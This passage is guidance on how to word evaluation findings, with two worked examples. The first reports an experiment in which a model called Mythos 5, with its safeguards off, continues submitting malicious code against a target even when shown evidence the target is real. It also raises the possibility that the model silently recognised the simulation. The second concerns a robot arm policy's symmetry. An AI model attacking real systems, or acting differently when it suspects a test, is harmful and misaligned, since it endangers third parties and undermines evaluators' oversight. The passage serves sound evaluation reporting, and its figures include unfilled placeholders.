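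### How to word a finding

A reader can judge a finding only if its wording includes the range of situations, the number of runs, the changes the analyst made and the questions that remain open. "Mythos 5 ignores evidence that its target is real" omits all of these. A fuller version would be:

We resumed Mythos 5 from one recorded attempt, at the point where it was about to submit malicious code. Its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the command results were simulated. We added to its summary between 0 and 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real and unrelated to the test, with 25 runs at each of nine levels. The attack rate did not fall as we added evidence, and with 16 pieces the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. We did not test tasks outside cybersecurity, or instructions placed in the user's own message.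 We cannot rule out that the model recognised the simulation without saying so.

For the pusher, "Policy 1 does not care which way the scene is turned" would become:

We analysed 32,000 recorded runs of Policy 1 in a simulated square pen, with the arm's base at the centre and starting positions spread evenly around it. Discriminators could not distinguish the recordings from copies turned by 90° or 180° (50% accuracy), but they distinguished reflected copies slightly better than chance (55% and 56%). The test set contained [number] runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of [range] for each figure. We did not change the policy's inputs or activations, and the discriminators received no motor commands. We did not test other pens, off-centre starting positions or whether the results help an operator predict what the arm will do. These results do not rank the features the policy uses or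 identify the reward it optimises.
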